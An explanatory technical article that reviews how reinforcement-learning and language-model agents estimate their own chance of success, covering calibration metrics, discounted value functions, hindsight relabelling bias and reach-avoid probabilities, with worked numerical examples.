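# How Goal-Directed Agents Predict Their Own Success Before Acting

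## What does it mean for an agent to predict its own success?

An artificial agent predicts its own success when it, or a component attached to it, estimates the probability of achieving a goal while the outcome is unknown. This estimate matters because a failed attempt can waste an hour of computing, produce a wrong booking or make a robot arm hit a cabinet door. With a reasonably accurate estimate, an agent can decline a task, ask a person for help or choose another goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and reward, have built such estimates for years, mostly to decide what an agent should practise next. Researchers working on large language models came to the same problem by studying how far to trust a model's answers.

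*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a typical case. A software engineer wants a coding agent, a language model that can read a repository, edit files and run tests, to fix an error in an authentication service. Before the agent writes any code, she asks for the chance of success, and the answer is 72%. A second agent watches the work in progress and estimates 78%. A third reviews the finished patch and estimates 92%. A fourth, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

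This one failure doesn't show that the 72% estimate was wrong. About 28 in every 100 tasks with a true 72% chance of success fail, and this may have been one of them. Over 100 tasks, though, the agents were overconfident. To judge such an estimate, we first need to define what it is a probability of, and then look at many tasks.

### Success probability

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. A reward is a number that scores the agent's behaviour; here it is nearly always 1 for achieving the goal and 0 for anything else. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy takes the goal as an input, so the agent can use one policy to pursue many goals. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*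 (2025), each episode starts with a goal drawn from a goal space, the set of all goals the agent may receive. A goal in this set-up is usually a state that the agent should bring about.

In a language-model agent, the language model is the policy. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of booking a flight. At each turn, the model reads the log of the interaction and produces an action, which may be a question to the customer, a database query or reasoning. The customer or the database returns an observation, which is added to the log before the next turn. Part of the state stays hidden because the agent learns what the airline's database contains only by querying it.

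With these pieces the central quantity is easy to write down. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a system that lets a language-model agent choose its own practice goals, define success probability in this way:

$$P_\pi(s,g)=\Pr\big(\text{the agent achieves } g \text{ within } H \text{ steps} \mid \text{start } s,\ \text{policy } \pi\big)$$

Because the reward is 1 or 0, this probability equals the average reward over many episodes, so anyone who can rerun the agent can estimate it as the fraction of runs that succeed. Twelve successes in forty runs gives an estimate of 0.3. The probability depends on the policy, start, goal and step limit. The step limit is the easiest to forget, but a forecast made for one limit can be wrong for another. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, allowed their agents 70 tool calls per software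 task, while Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, allowed 80 per research question.

The policy in the formula also specifies whose success is being predicted. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, one agent does the work and another, built on the same model, estimates the chance of success. Gaven and colleagues train two versions of one language model, one to act and one to estimate. Both count as self-prediction in a loose sense, since the forecaster shares its base model with the acting agent.

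Some of the randomness in whether an agent succeeds comes from the agent itself. A language model samples its words, so the same task can go well on one run and badly on the next, which is why Li and colleagues ran each model eight times on every question. But if the world and the agent's policy are both deterministic, each attempt has a success probability of exactly 0 or 1, and a forecast of 0.72 can only reflect the forecaster's uncertainty. Kaddour and colleagues allow for this by defining their target as the probability of success given the information available to the estimator. Whether the probability describes randomness or missing information, the way to test the forecasts is to compare them with the results over many tasks.

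An agent that knows how often each step of a task succeeds can multiply those rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task, but the product is correct only if the steps succeed independently. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) extended DIARC, a software architecture for robots, to calculate this product for any action sequence the robot has not yet performed, and demonstrated it on a Nao, a small commercial humanoid. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the calculation can fail when two steps depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is one quarter. If both steps need heads, the whole task succeeds half the time, but if one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds. An agent's steps are seldom independent, because each one builds on the results of earlier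 steps.

### Feasibility, reachability and competence

The statement that an agent "can" achieve a goal is ambiguous. It may refer to feasibility, which is whether any policy could achieve the goal. It may refer to reachability, which is how likely the agent is to reach a goal state from its current state under a stated policy, or how quickly it would do so. Or it may refer to competence, which is the current policy's probability of success as a function over the whole goal space.

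An agent can fail to reach a goal even when the goal is feasible. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to walk to any cell of an open 8×8 grid within 16 one-cell steps. The two most distant cells are 14 steps apart, so every goal is feasible from every start. Yet the trained policies reached the goal from only 44% of the start–goal pairs on average, and twenty training runs with identical settings ranged from 26% to 67%. Because the world and the policies were deterministic, each policy either always succeeded or always failed on a given pair, and the 44% is an average over both kinds of pairs.

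A goal in the far corner is 14 steps away under a shortest-path policy. Under a trained policy, the agent may fall into a loop and never arrive, or take a detour and arrive at step 20. In the second case, the corner is reachable in the long run, but the attempt still counts as a failure because it exceeds the step limit. If the limit were cut to 10 steps, the goal would not be feasible, since even the shortest path takes 14.

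The difference matters in practice because an infeasible goal should be abandoned, while one outside an agent's competence may call for more practice or a better agent. An agent cannot always distinguish the two from its past attempts, since an unbroken run of failures fits both. Reinforcement learning methods usually address reachability through a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that this estimate can be read as a distance to the goal under some conditions.

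### Timing and training

Estimates of success differ in when the agent makes them. Roboticists had terms for this before language-model agents existed. Frasca and colleagues distinguish self-assessment before a task (a priori), during it (in situ) and after it (a posteriori). Barkan and colleagues use "in-advance" and "after-the-fact" confidence, while Li and colleagues distinguish predicting failure before completion from detecting it at completion. How useful an estimate is can depend on when it is made. Li and colleagues had agents state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the final step ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, compared with 60% for confidence halfway through and 50% for guessing.

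Outcome-trained predictors are fitted to the agent's actual results. Gaven and colleagues store recent episodes as pairs of goal and result, and train their estimator to give high probabilities to goals the agent achieved and low ones to goals it missed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, has an agent write a confidence figure beside each action and rewards the agent when the figure is close to the episode's eventual result. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a supervised calibrator for agent runs.

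In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) use no such training. They score a run by the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens (the word fragments it writes), by the agreement among repeated runs, or by asking the model to review its transcript. They use outcomes only to check how good the scores were.

The two distinctions are independent, and work exists for every combination:

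| | Fitted to outcomes | Not fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | Competence estimator of Gaven and colleagues | In-advance confidence in Barkan and colleagues |
| During | Trained step confidence of Hathidara | Untrained step confidence in Li and colleagues |
| After | Calibrator in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* | Transcript review in Bouchard and Chauhan |

A probability in words or figures can therefore fall in either column. So can a model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, because if the rewards shaped only its actions, nobody has fitted its forecasts to anything. The right-hand column also includes agents that are not language models. On the grid, Dash computes the share of cells next to a goal from which the trained policy steps straight onto it. If the share is zero, the policy cannot reach the goal from any other cell. A fixed rule, based on the policy's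 choices and not its past results, flags goals with a share of one half or less. Of the goals it flagged, 92% were low-success (precision 0.92), and it caught 93% of all low-success goals (recall 0.93).

Here, an open-loop uncertainty measure means one from the right-hand column, a score taken from a model's outputs or token probabilities that nobody has fitted to the results of the model's attempts. By this definition, a confidence figure that an untrained agent states at step 40, after forty results from its tools, is still open-loop. The term has other uses. In control engineering, an open-loop controller acts without feedback. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) applies the term to the language model alone, because the model keeps no memory between steps except what the surrounding software puts back into its prompt. Oh and colleagues criticise uncertainty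 measures that assume a static system, where nothing new arrives after the first prompt, and that could fairly be called open-loop too.

Some estimates are hard to classify as made before acting. The "before" agent of Kaddour and colleagues may read files, search the code and look through the version history, but it may not run code or change anything. Its estimate still counts because it has gathered information without trying out a solution. Hidden reasoning is harder to classify, because on a single-step programming problem a reasoning model can write the entire solution in its private thoughts before giving its "advance" estimate. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for those problems.

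The same paper also reports a test that fits neither column of the table. Models were offered nine programming contracts in a row, with the results of earlier contracts left in the prompt. There was no fitting, because no parameters changed, but the models had seen their own successes and failures, which an open-loop measure excludes.

Rehearsal is even harder to classify. An agent might run the whole task several times in a sandbox, then estimate its odds before the real attempt. Whether that estimate is open-loop depends on what the agent uses from the rehearsals. Bouchard and Chauhan measure how well three extra runs agree with the original, without checking whether any of them succeeded, so their method is open-loop. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot agent can request full rehearsals and read their outcomes before it submits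 its program. Any forecast it made at that point would be based on outcomes, even if it only counted successes, so it would not be open-loop.

An agent's success rate in practice is a reliable predictor only to the extent that practice matches the real task. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents practise physical tasks on a two-armed robot, normally until they succeeded ten times in a row. They then froze each control program and ran it on ten scenes laid out by a human operator. The programs succeeded less often on these scenes than in practice. The starting states had changed, and a program's probability of success depends on its starting state. Ten successes in a row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that works three times in four has about a 6% chance of such a streak in any ten attempts, and the agents normally kept practising until they got one.

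### Scoring the forecasts

A set of forecasts can be good in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, so about 70% of the tasks that get a forecast of 0.7 should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail.

Suppose an agent tries ten tasks and succeeds at three. The first forecaster gives every task 0.8, the second gives every task 0.3, and the third gives 0.9 to each of the three successes and 0.7 to each of the seven failures. The usual measures treat them very differently:

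| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every task | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for successes, 0.7 for failures | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar forecasts, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The first forecaster has a single group with a gap of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The third has a group of successes with a gap of 0.1 and a group of failures with a gap of 0.7, so its ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52.

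The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A constant forecast of 0.8 scores 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The three successes and seven failures form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The third forecaster ranks all 21 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The constant forecasters tie on every pair, and each tie counts as half, so their AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

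So the second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tasks will succeed, a possibility Lin and colleagues also point out. The third knows exactly which tasks will succeed but has the worst calibration of all. Calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures therefore have to be measured separately.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and lower is better. Murphy's 1973 decomposition, which Lin and colleagues cite, expresses the score as a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecaster that always predicts 0.8 scores 0.25 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.46. The third forecaster, which ranks the tasks perfectly, scores 0.35 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.35. It has the better score despite its larger miscalibration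 penalty because it gets the full credit for separation.

ECE also has problems, because it depends on how forecasts are grouped and how many tasks are sampled. The 0.52 above assumes that 0.7 and 0.9 fall into different groups, as they do with the ten equal-width groups that Hathidara uses. If both fall into one wide group, the average forecast is 0.76 against a success rate of 0.3, so ECE drops to 0.46 although no forecast has changed. According to Lin and colleagues, such choices of grouping can change which method scores best. Small samples can raise ECE even when the forecasts are correct. If every task truly had a 0.3 chance of success and the forecaster gave 0.3 each time, ten tasks would still show an average ECE of about 0.11, because the number of successes varies by luck.

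AUROC depends on which attempts one compares. Hathidara separates comparisons between tasks from comparisons between several attempts at the same task. A forecaster may know that one puzzle is harder than another without knowing which of six attempts at the harder one will succeed. Estimates made before acting can do little more than compare tasks, because all six attempts look alike at the start and the forecaster has no basis for telling them apart.

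Payoffs illustrate the gap between the measures. Barkan and colleagues awarded a notional dollar for each completed contract and deducted one for each failure, so a contract is worth accepting when the chance of success is above one half. On the ten tasks, the forecaster that always predicts 0.8 accepts every contract and loses four dollars, while the one that always predicts 0.3 declines them all and breaks even. The third forecaster ranks the tasks perfectly, but it also accepts every contract and loses four dollars.

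The third forecaster is easy to fix. If we accept only its forecasts above 0.8, it earns three dollars, the most possible. No cut-off achieves this for the forecaster that always predicts 0.3. But finding the right cut-off requires a record of past outcomes, and a measure corrected in that way is no longer open-loop. Kaddour and colleagues made a similar correction to the estimates that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, gave when reviewing finished patches. They used Platt scaling, which passes the estimates through an S-shaped curve fitted to the results. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, so the corrected estimates matched the observed success rates almost exactly. But they still ranked a success above a failure only 58% of the time, because the curve doesn't change the order of the estimates.

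## When does a value function measure the chance of reaching a goal?

Most reinforcement learning agents use a value function to help choose their actions. If the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, a high value should mean a good chance of reaching it. How closely the value matches that chance depends on what the reward is, whether later rewards count for less, and whether the episode ends at the goal.

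### Success probability without a discount

Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal (mathematicians call such a goal absorbing), and the agent receives a reward of 1 on that step and 0 on every other step. The total reward for each episode is then either 1 or 0, so the value, which is the average total, equals the probability of reaching the goal.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, prove that a value function can measure the chance of reaching a goal in tasks that can also end in failure. They divide the final states into a target set and a failure set, such as a robot arm's irrecoverable positions. An episode ends when the robot first enters either set. The value is then the chance of entering the target set before the failure set, called the reach-avoid probability.

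An agent can learn this number without storing whole episodes, because a state's chance of success is the average of the chances at the states that may follow it:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the target set}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the failure set}\\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a state leads with equal odds to one state with value 0.9 and another with value 0.5, its own value is their average, 0.7. Temporal-difference learning applies this rule to experience. After each observed step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent moves its estimate for $s$ a little towards its estimate for $s'$.

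This probability has no step limit, so a policy that always arrives on step 10,000 has a value of 1. A value function that predicts success within $H$ steps must also take the number of remaining steps as input and equal 0 when none remain.

The rule also requires every episode to end eventually. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. The looping policies on Dash's grid show why it is necessary. If a policy moves back and forth between cells A and B forever, the rule only requires the two cells to have the same value. The correct value is 0, but 0.5 and 1 also satisfy the rule, and no experience in the loop moves the estimate towards 0.

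Fontanari and colleagues had a related problem when they removed the target set in tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The only fixed value left was 0 for a fall, and a value function that is 0 everywhere satisfies that rule. The trained network classified every test state as unsafe, including the 23.6% from which the robot was at least 99% likely to stay up.

### Discounting mixes probability with speed

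Most systems avoid the trouble with loops by discounting. They multiply a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. In the loop, the value of A must then equal $\gamma^2$ times itself, so it must be 0. But the value now depends on when the agent reaches the goal as well as whether it does.

Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the agent reaches the goal, with $\gamma^\tau$ counted as 0 if it never does. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, a method by which agents choose goals to explore, write the discounted value as the average of $\gamma^\tau$. Park and colleagues split the same quantity into two factors (up to one extra power of $\gamma$, because they count the delay from the next step):

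$$V=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]=\Pr(\text{success})\times\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}\mid\text{success}]$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in 50 steps has value $0.98^{50}=0.364$, and a goal that it reaches 40% of the time, in 5 steps, has value $0.4\times0.98^{5}=0.362$.

| | Certain, 50 steps | 40% chance, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 1 | 0.4 |
| Value with $\gamma=0.98$ | 0.364 | 0.362 |
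| Value with $\gamma=0.999$ | 0.951 | 0.398 |

A difference of 0.002 is far smaller than the error of any learned value function, so in practice the agent cannot tell these goals apart by value. This hardly matters for an agent exploring a simulator, because a failed attempt takes only five steps and the agent can try again, but it matters a great deal for a robot that breaks something when it fails.

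A discount closer to 1 separates the two goals, as the last row shows. But it also gives nearly full weight to rewards far in the future, so errors spread further from one estimate to the next during training, and an estimate stuck in a loop shrinks towards 0 only slowly.

Park and colleagues defend the discounted value by arguing that their planner compares plans of roughly equal length. The speed factor is then about the same for every plan, so ranking plans by value agrees with ranking them by probability. Each step is also a whole subgoal, such as folding a towel, rather than a single motor command. At a discount of 0.98, one extra subgoal lowers the value by only 2%, whereas if each motor command counted as a step, a detour of 50 commands would lower it by 64%. The defence is reasonable for choosing between plans, but the discounted value still isn't a probability.

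### Distances and visits

Many systems use a different reward, −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal. Without a discount, the value is then minus the average number of steps to the goal, and this average is infinite if there is any chance of never arriving. With a discount, an episode that arrives after $\tau$ steps collects

$$-(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{\tau-1})=-\frac{1-\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma}$$

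If $V$ is the value learned with a penalty of −1 per step, then $1+(1-\gamma)V$ is the average of $\gamma^\tau$, which is the discounted value from before. When $\gamma$ is 0.98, an agent that never reaches the goal has $V=-50$, and the formula converts this to 0.

Converting values into distances doesn't distinguish a distant goal from an unlikely one. The two example goals have step-penalty values of −31.8 and −31.9. If a planner converts these into distances by assuming the agent is certain to reach each goal, it gets 50 steps for the first and 50.4 for the second. But the second goal is only five steps away when the agent reaches it, and the other 45 or so steps come from the 60% chance of failure. The converted distance is accurate only when the policy always reaches the goal, and in the same number of steps each time.

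A different problem arises if the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. The agent then collects a reward on every step it spends there, so the value measures discounted time at the goal. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal on step 5 but leaves immediately and never returns. Its value is 0.90. A second policy reaches the goal only one time in ten, also on step 5, but stays there for good. Its value is 4.5, five times as high with a tenth of the success rate. A value above 1 is an obvious warning sign because it can't be a probability, but a policy that rarely reaches the goal and stays once it does can easily have a value below 1 that looks like a good chance of success.

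### What a discounted value guarantees

A discounted value does still say something about the success probability. Let $p$ be the chance of reaching the goal within $n$ steps. An episode that succeeds in time adds at most 1 to the average of $\gamma^\tau$. Any other episode arrives on step $n+1$ at the earliest, so it adds at most $\gamma^{n+1}$. The value is therefore at most $p+(1-p)\gamma^{n+1}$, and solving for $p$ gives

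$$p\;\ge\;\frac{V-\gamma^{n+1}}{1-\gamma^{n+1}}$$

Yang and colleagues prove this bound, which holds in random environments as well as deterministic ones. For $\gamma=0.98$ it guarantees the following chances of success:

| Step limit | If the value is 0.364 | If the value is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 84% |
| 100 | 27% | 89% |
| 200 | 35% | 90% |

Only a high value guarantees a high chance of reaching the goal within a step limit. The agent that is certain to arrive in 50 steps has a value of 0.364, which guarantees only a 1% chance of arriving within 50 steps, because a policy that nearly always arrives just after the limit could have the same value. However long the limit, the guaranteed chance never exceeds the value itself, since a value of 0.364 could also come from a policy that succeeds immediately 36.4% of the time and otherwise never succeeds.

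The same reasoning gives an upper bound on $p$. Each success within $n$ steps adds at least $\gamma^n$ to the return, so $p$ is at most $V/\gamma^n$. With a value of 0.364 and a limit of 20 steps, the chance of success is between 0 and 55%.

All of this assumes the value is exact. If a learned value of 0.9 may be too high by 0.1, the safe value to use in the bound is 0.8, and the guarantee at 100 steps drops from 89% to 77%.

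*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that avoids the ambiguity by learning the whole distribution of arrival times instead of one average. The learning rule sets the arrival time from each state to one step more than the arrival time from the next. The arrival time is zero at the goal and infinite if the episode ends anywhere else. A small network outputs a histogram with one bar for each possible number of steps. Adding up the first $n$ bars gives the chance of success within $n$ steps, for any $n$ the histogram covers. Weighting each bar by the matching power of $\gamma$ and adding up the results still gives the discounted value.

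For the 40% goal, the histogram would put 0.4 on step 5 and 0.6 on the last bar, which collects both late arrivals and failures. The histogram needs enough bars to separate slow successes from failures. With the 16 bars Zhao and colleagues used, the goal that takes 50 steps would look the same as one the agent never reaches.

### Hindsight relabelling and survivorship bias

The derivations above concern exact values, but agents have to learn theirs from data. When the only reward comes at the goal, an untrained agent may go thousands of episodes without receiving one. The standard remedy is hindsight relabelling, introduced in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay (HER). If the agent set out for the kitchen and ended up in the hall, the training algorithm relabels the hall as the goal and counts the episode as a success. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual recipe,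 in which one sample out of $k+1$ keeps its original goal and the others are given a state that the agent reached later in the same episode. Since $k$ is usually 4 or 8, between 80% and 89% of the training goals are states that the agent later reached.

In a deterministic environment, this relabelling does no harm. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so the fact that the agent later reached the hall adds no information about what the action does. In a random environment, relabelling creates a survivorship bias. Schramm and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a grid that can take a long safe path or a short one across a square with a 75% chance of stopping it. An episode that ends on that square never reaches the goals beyond it, so relabelling never uses the episode as evidence about those goals.

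A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the robot tries the crossing 100 times, $k$ is 4, and relabelling always substitutes the final state of the episode. The robot gets across 25 times, and all 25 episodes count as successes for the far goal, 5 under the original label and 20 under a new label that names the same place. Of the 75 failures, only the 15 that keep their original label count as failures to reach the far goal. The other 60 are relabelled as successes at reaching the bad square. The training data therefore contain 25 successes in 40 attempts at the far goal, or 62.5%, when the true rate is 25%.

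Schramm and colleagues derive the general formula. In slightly simplified notation, among samples that relabelling assigns to goal $g$, the next state $s'$ appears with probability

$$P(s'\mid s,a,g)=\frac{P(g\text{ chosen later}\mid s')}{P(g\text{ chosen later}\mid s,a)}\;P(s'\mid s,a)$$

For the crossing, the fraction is 1/0.25 = 4. An event with a 25% chance therefore happens every time in the relabelled samples, which matches the count of 20 out of 20.

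The count depends on the new label exactly matching the old goal, which almost never happens when goals are points in a continuous space. Schramm and colleagues prove that in such spaces the bias at the exact commanded goal vanishes, provided the value function takes the policy's goal and the rewarded goal as separate inputs. In practice, a neural network shares its parameters across neighbouring goals, so inflated values at those goals raise the value at the commanded goal, and the correction may need an unacceptable amount of data.

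In one of their experiments, the agent has an action that teleports it to a random place and then freezes it for the rest of the episode. With ordinary relabelling, the agent learned to use this action every time, because wherever it landed was treated in hindsight as its goal, so every teleport counted as a success. In another experiment, a simulated car learned to run a red light.

USHER corrects the bias by reweighting samples. It relabels only the goal that determines the reward and leaves the policy's own goal unchanged. It also learns how likely each goal is to be chosen as a new label, and uses this to give less weight to samples that survivorship has made too common. Drawing a small share of goals at random keeps the weights from growing too large. The method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and in practice it limits the size of the weights, which reintroduces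 some bias.

On a simulated robot that throws a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, the corrected method succeeded 75% of the time, against 55% for ordinary relabelling. On a simulated wheeled robot that sometimes met a blocked path, the success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. On the physical version of that robot, the corrected method succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials and ordinary relabelling in 4 out of 10, too few trials to mean much.

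Schramm and colleagues compared the value at the starting state with the discounted reward the agent then collected. On the small grid, ordinary relabelling overestimated the value, while USHER converged to the right one. In the throwing task, USHER's values were too low. The simulator draws the wind once per episode, so later outcomes depend on wind that the robot's state doesn't include, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

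### Values learned from recorded data

When failures have serious consequences, researchers often train on a fixed set of recordings instead of the agent's own attempts. The values then need to be checked even if the reward and the discount are right.

Park and colleagues recorded people operating a robot arm remotely, including the attempts that went wrong, and trained a planner to predict which sequences of subgoals succeed. They fitted its value function with an expectile loss, borrowed from a method called implicit Q-learning. An ordinary squared error treats outcomes above and below the estimate alike, so the best estimate is the average. An expectile loss with level 0.7 multiplies the squared error by 0.7 when the outcome is better than the estimate and by 0.3 when it is worse. For a goal that succeeds 40% of the time, the fitted value $V$ is the one that balances the two sides:

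$$0.7\times0.4\times(1-V)=0.3\times0.6\times V$$

The solution is 0.61, so the fitted value overstates a 40% chance as 61%. The overestimate also compounds when the agent learns from one step to the next. If success requires two steps in a row that each have a 50% chance of working, the true chance is 25% but the fitted value is 49%.

Favouring the better outcomes is useful because recordings mix skilful and clumsy actions, and planning requires an estimate of what the best of them would achieve, without guessing about actions that nobody tried. But the loss doesn't distinguish good actions from lucky ones. Favouring better outcomes estimates the results of a better policy when outcomes differ because of how the operator moved, but it counts luck as skill when they differ because the plug happened to slip.

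A level below 0.5 lowers the value instead. At 0.3, the goal with a 40% chance of success gets a value of 0.22. Park and colleagues set the level to 0.7 in the main text and call the result conservative, but they specify a level below 0.5 in the appendix. The same goal could therefore get a value of 0.61 or 0.22, and neither is the success probability in their proof.

The other difficulty is that the recordings describe the success of human operators, which may differ from the robot's. In the real-robot experiment, operators had to put a towel in a cabinet and close the lid. They succeeded 18 times out of 20 when they folded the towel first and 3 times out of 20 when they didn't. When the object was a sponge and a clock was in the way, they succeeded 20 times out of 21 when they pushed the clock aside and once in 20 when they left it. A value function that fitted these records perfectly would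 predict a 90% chance of success for folding the towel and 95% for pushing the clock, but the robot, choosing its own plans, succeeded 55% of the time with towels and 65% to 75% with sponges.

Some of that gap may come from the robot sometimes choosing the worse plan. But the controller that moves the arm is a different policy from the human operators, trained only on their successful attempts, so we shouldn't expect it to match their success rates. The values can still rank plans usefully, because the robot will usually fail at plans that people fail at. In simulation, scoring plans with the value function instead of the model's own confidence raised success from 50% to 61% at inserting plugs and from 66% to 75% at packing a drawer.

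### False confidence about impossible goals

Relabelling leaves another gap in the data. It substitutes only goals that the agent reached, so the value function is trained on few examples of goals that no policy could reach. This is a small problem when a person sets sensible goals, but a larger one when a generative model proposes them.

Zhao and colleagues study planners of this kind in a grid game they built, where the agent has to find a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. A generator proposes intermediate states to aim for, but some are infeasible. A proposed state may not exist in the game, such as a map with no agent on it. It may also be a real state that the agent can no longer reach. For example, an agent that has picked up the sword can't return to a state without it, because the game doesn't allow dropping the sword.

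The generator produced the first kind about 3% of the time and the second about 5%. Even these low rates matter, because a planner compares many proposals and picks the most promising. If 8% of proposals are infeasible and the proposals are independent, a batch of ten contains at least one infeasible state 57% of the time. If the value function has never learned to score such states low, the planner may well choose an infeasible shortcut to the monster.

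Relabelling within an episode never produces an impossible goal, so more data of the same sort won't fix this. Zhao and colleagues therefore take only half of the training goals from the current episode. A quarter come from the generator itself, so that the estimator is trained on the kind of proposals it will later evaluate. The other quarter are states from other episodes of the same task, which train the estimator to recognise that a state reached in one episode may be unreachable from the current state. When a goal is impossible, each update moves the predicted arrival time one step later, until all the probability is in the last bin of the histogram.

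The game is small enough to compute the true arrival times exactly, so they could check the estimates against them. Over 20 training runs, the new estimator's errors on both kinds of infeasible state were much smaller than those of the planner's original estimates. Planners that used the new estimator chose fewer impossible subgoals and did better on new maps. The exact ground truth makes the comparison strong, but it covers only the expected number of steps, not the success probabilities that the same histogram provides.

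Yang and colleagues' agents choose exploration goals by multiplying each goal's value by its rarity. If the values were exact, an unreachable goal would score 0 however rare it was. Learned values are only approximate, so in two grid worlds where the reachable cells are known, the agents still chose some unreachable goals early in training, though about one-eighth as often as agents that used rarity alone.

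The agent also uses the value to check its progress. In a deterministic environment with exact values, the value of the goal should rise by a factor of $1/\gamma$ with every step towards it. If the value falls below what it was when the agent chose the goal, then either the agent can't reach the goal or the first estimate was wrong, and the agent picks another goal. Agents that kept one goal for the whole episode chose unreachable goals more often than those that applied the check. In a random environment, the value may fall because of bad luck, but giving up the goal can still be sensible because the agent is worse placed to reach it than before.

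### Tests against real outcomes

The most direct way to test a learned success probability is to run the agent many times from the same state and count how often it succeeds. Fontanari and colleagues tested their undiscounted reach-avoid values this way in two simulated systems, using 1,000 states per system and running the policy 4,000 times from each state. In one system, Hopper had to travel past a marker without falling while random disturbances changed its speed. In the other, a drone had to overtake an opponent before a gate.

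The main comparison was with a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every moment. In a one-dimensional example, where the noise could occasionally reach four standard deviations, the worst-case method found no state outside the target from which success was guaranteed, even though the policy succeeded with high probability from many of them. A worst-case guarantee is therefore unsuitable for forecasting success under ordinary noise, because it doesn't measure how likely the policy is to succeed.

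They then checked whether each method could identify states with at least a 99% chance of success. With 4,000 runs, the margin of error for a state whose true rate is near 99% is roughly half a percentage point, so they set aside states too close to 99% to classify, which made up fewer than 4.5% in every experiment. On the drone race, the learned probabilities missed fewer dangerous states than the worst-case method at its standard setting. With a stricter setting, the worst-case method caught up but raised false alarms on more than 6% of states. On Hopper, the learned probabilities gave almost no false alarms, and their typical rate of missed dangers was about four percentage points lower than the worst-case method's. The learned probabilities also took longer to compute, at more than eight hours for Hopper compared with six minutes for the worst-case method.

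This test checks only whether the prediction and the true chance fall on the same side of 99%. A state with a true chance of 60% and a prediction of 20% counts as correct, because both numbers are below 99%. The results therefore support using the values as an alarm at that threshold, but they don't show whether a prediction of 0.7 means a 70% chance of reaching the goal.

A second experiment used the values to decide when to intervene. Hopper ran under a fast but fragile policy and switched to a steadier backup whenever the backup's predicted chance of success was about to drop below 99%.

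| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Success without the switch | Success with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 (as in training) | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 | 83.1% | 91.0% |

The switch helped at every noise level. But at the level used in training, 2.8% of runs failed, nearly three times the 1% that a correct 99% threshold would allow. Results varied widely between the 11 repetitions. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the fast policy led the robot into states that were rare in the training data. If so, the values were less accurate in the situations where the robot needed them.

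Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, start with a learned value function and correct it using new runs. They too use a drone race, but theirs is deterministic, so a single run of 30 steps shows whether the policy succeeds from a given state. Their value function is positive where the policy should succeed and negative where it should fail. "Calibration" in their title means getting this sign right, not matching probabilities to success rates.

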